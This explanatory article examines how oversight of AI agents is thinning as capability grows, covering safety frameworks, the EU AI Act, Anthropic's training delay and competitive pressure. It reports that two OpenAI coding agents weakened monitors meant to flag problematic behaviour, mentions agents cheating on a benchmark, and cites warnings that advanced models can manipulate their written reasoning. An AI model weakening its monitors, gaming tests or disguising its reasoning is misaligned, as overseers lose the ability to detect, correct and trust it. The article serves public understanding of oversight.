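Some of this work affects the systems developers use for oversight. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Customers may complain about an ordinary product bug, but a weakened monitor raises fewer alarms, which can make everything look better.

A few software teams have stopped reading code. In early 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a small team at StrongDM, which sells security software for controlling access to computer systems, whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. The team tested its agents' work against realistic scenarios hidden from the agents, using imitations of the outside services its software connects to. This went further than Karpathy had recommended, which was to accept unread code only for throwaway projects.

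StrongDM's approach is a serious replacement for review, and hidden tests greatly reduced successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. But the team will catch only the faults that its scenarios trigger, so people still have to think of the right ones. Other companies have moved review to the end of the work instead of dropping it. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished changes ready for people to review by morning.

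### What the rules tie to capability

The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model with "high" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. A more capable model therefore needs more safeguards, even if it rarely makes mistakes.

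OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking capability. It restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Its researchers moved much of this capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction worked as intended for Astra but barely reduced total training.

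These frameworks mostly require tighter security, testing and monitoring, and rarely require a person to approve each action. A developer can follow its framework strictly and still make automatic approval the default for customers, as Anthropic does.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

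Capability is not on that list, so Article 14 doesn't automatically require more or less oversight for a more capable model. If a company upgrades its recruitment system and then lets it reject applicants without consulting anyone, the system needs stronger oversight because it has more autonomy. The online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. A separate part of the Act does depend on capability, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

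The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply with Article 14 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirement to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Anthropic has itself argued against rules that prescribe one form of oversight. In its study of Claude Code, it warned that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 is mostly compatible with this view, since it requires that people be able to intervene and generally leaves open how. (An exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.)

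Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, allows for less supervision as trust grows. For now, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident that it is right, although it may object openly. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. The company expects to give its models more autonomy as people get better at establishing whether the models' values and judgment deserve it. Under this approach, greater capability does not justify more autonomy unless people also have better evidence of the model's values.

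### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. No incident had prompted it. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the next generation of models requires a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic then had.

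As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In February it allowed only 24 hours for alignment tests before staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent. Those tests missed the behaviour that later caused incidents. The two waiting periods restrict different uses, but the longer one gives testers more time to find such problems before a model helps build its successor.

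Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international agreement. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay, during which Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

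### Why practice and the rules move in different directions

As models improve, users supervise them less, while most of the rules require more safeguards. Users have good reasons. They see an agent succeed day after day, and each approval takes time and rarely prevents anything. If the testers' 13.6% is roughly typical, users lose little safety by handing approvals to a model that is better at them. A typical mistake also does little harm, because users can usually undo it.

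The frameworks deal with mistakes and misuse that nobody can undo. A user who switches off approval requests weighs their own time against their own likely losses, but if a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, the victims have no say in how it was set up. Developers also have less information than a user who watches an agent fix the same kind of bug every day. Reading models' written reasoning is one of the main ways companies check what the models intend. Fortune (2026) reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

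When a shop uses a model as a refund agent, the two approaches hardly conflict, because the shop can let the agent run ordinary commands unattended while the developer secures the model and tests it for dangerous abilities. They conflict more inside the AI companies, which have the most capable models, the widest access and the greatest pressure to work quickly. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep its best coding agents for three months.

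Competition adds to this pressure. In July 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works there, discussed how it can erode oversight. A developer that has people read its agents' work may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so each may cut its checks further than it would if it could rely on the other to keep them. Competition can also weaken the rules that companies write for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because its rivals might carry on.

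Outsiders can hold a developer to its rules more easily if they know what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If other developers published the same figures, people could compare how fast each developer was handing work to agents with how well it was overseeing those agents.
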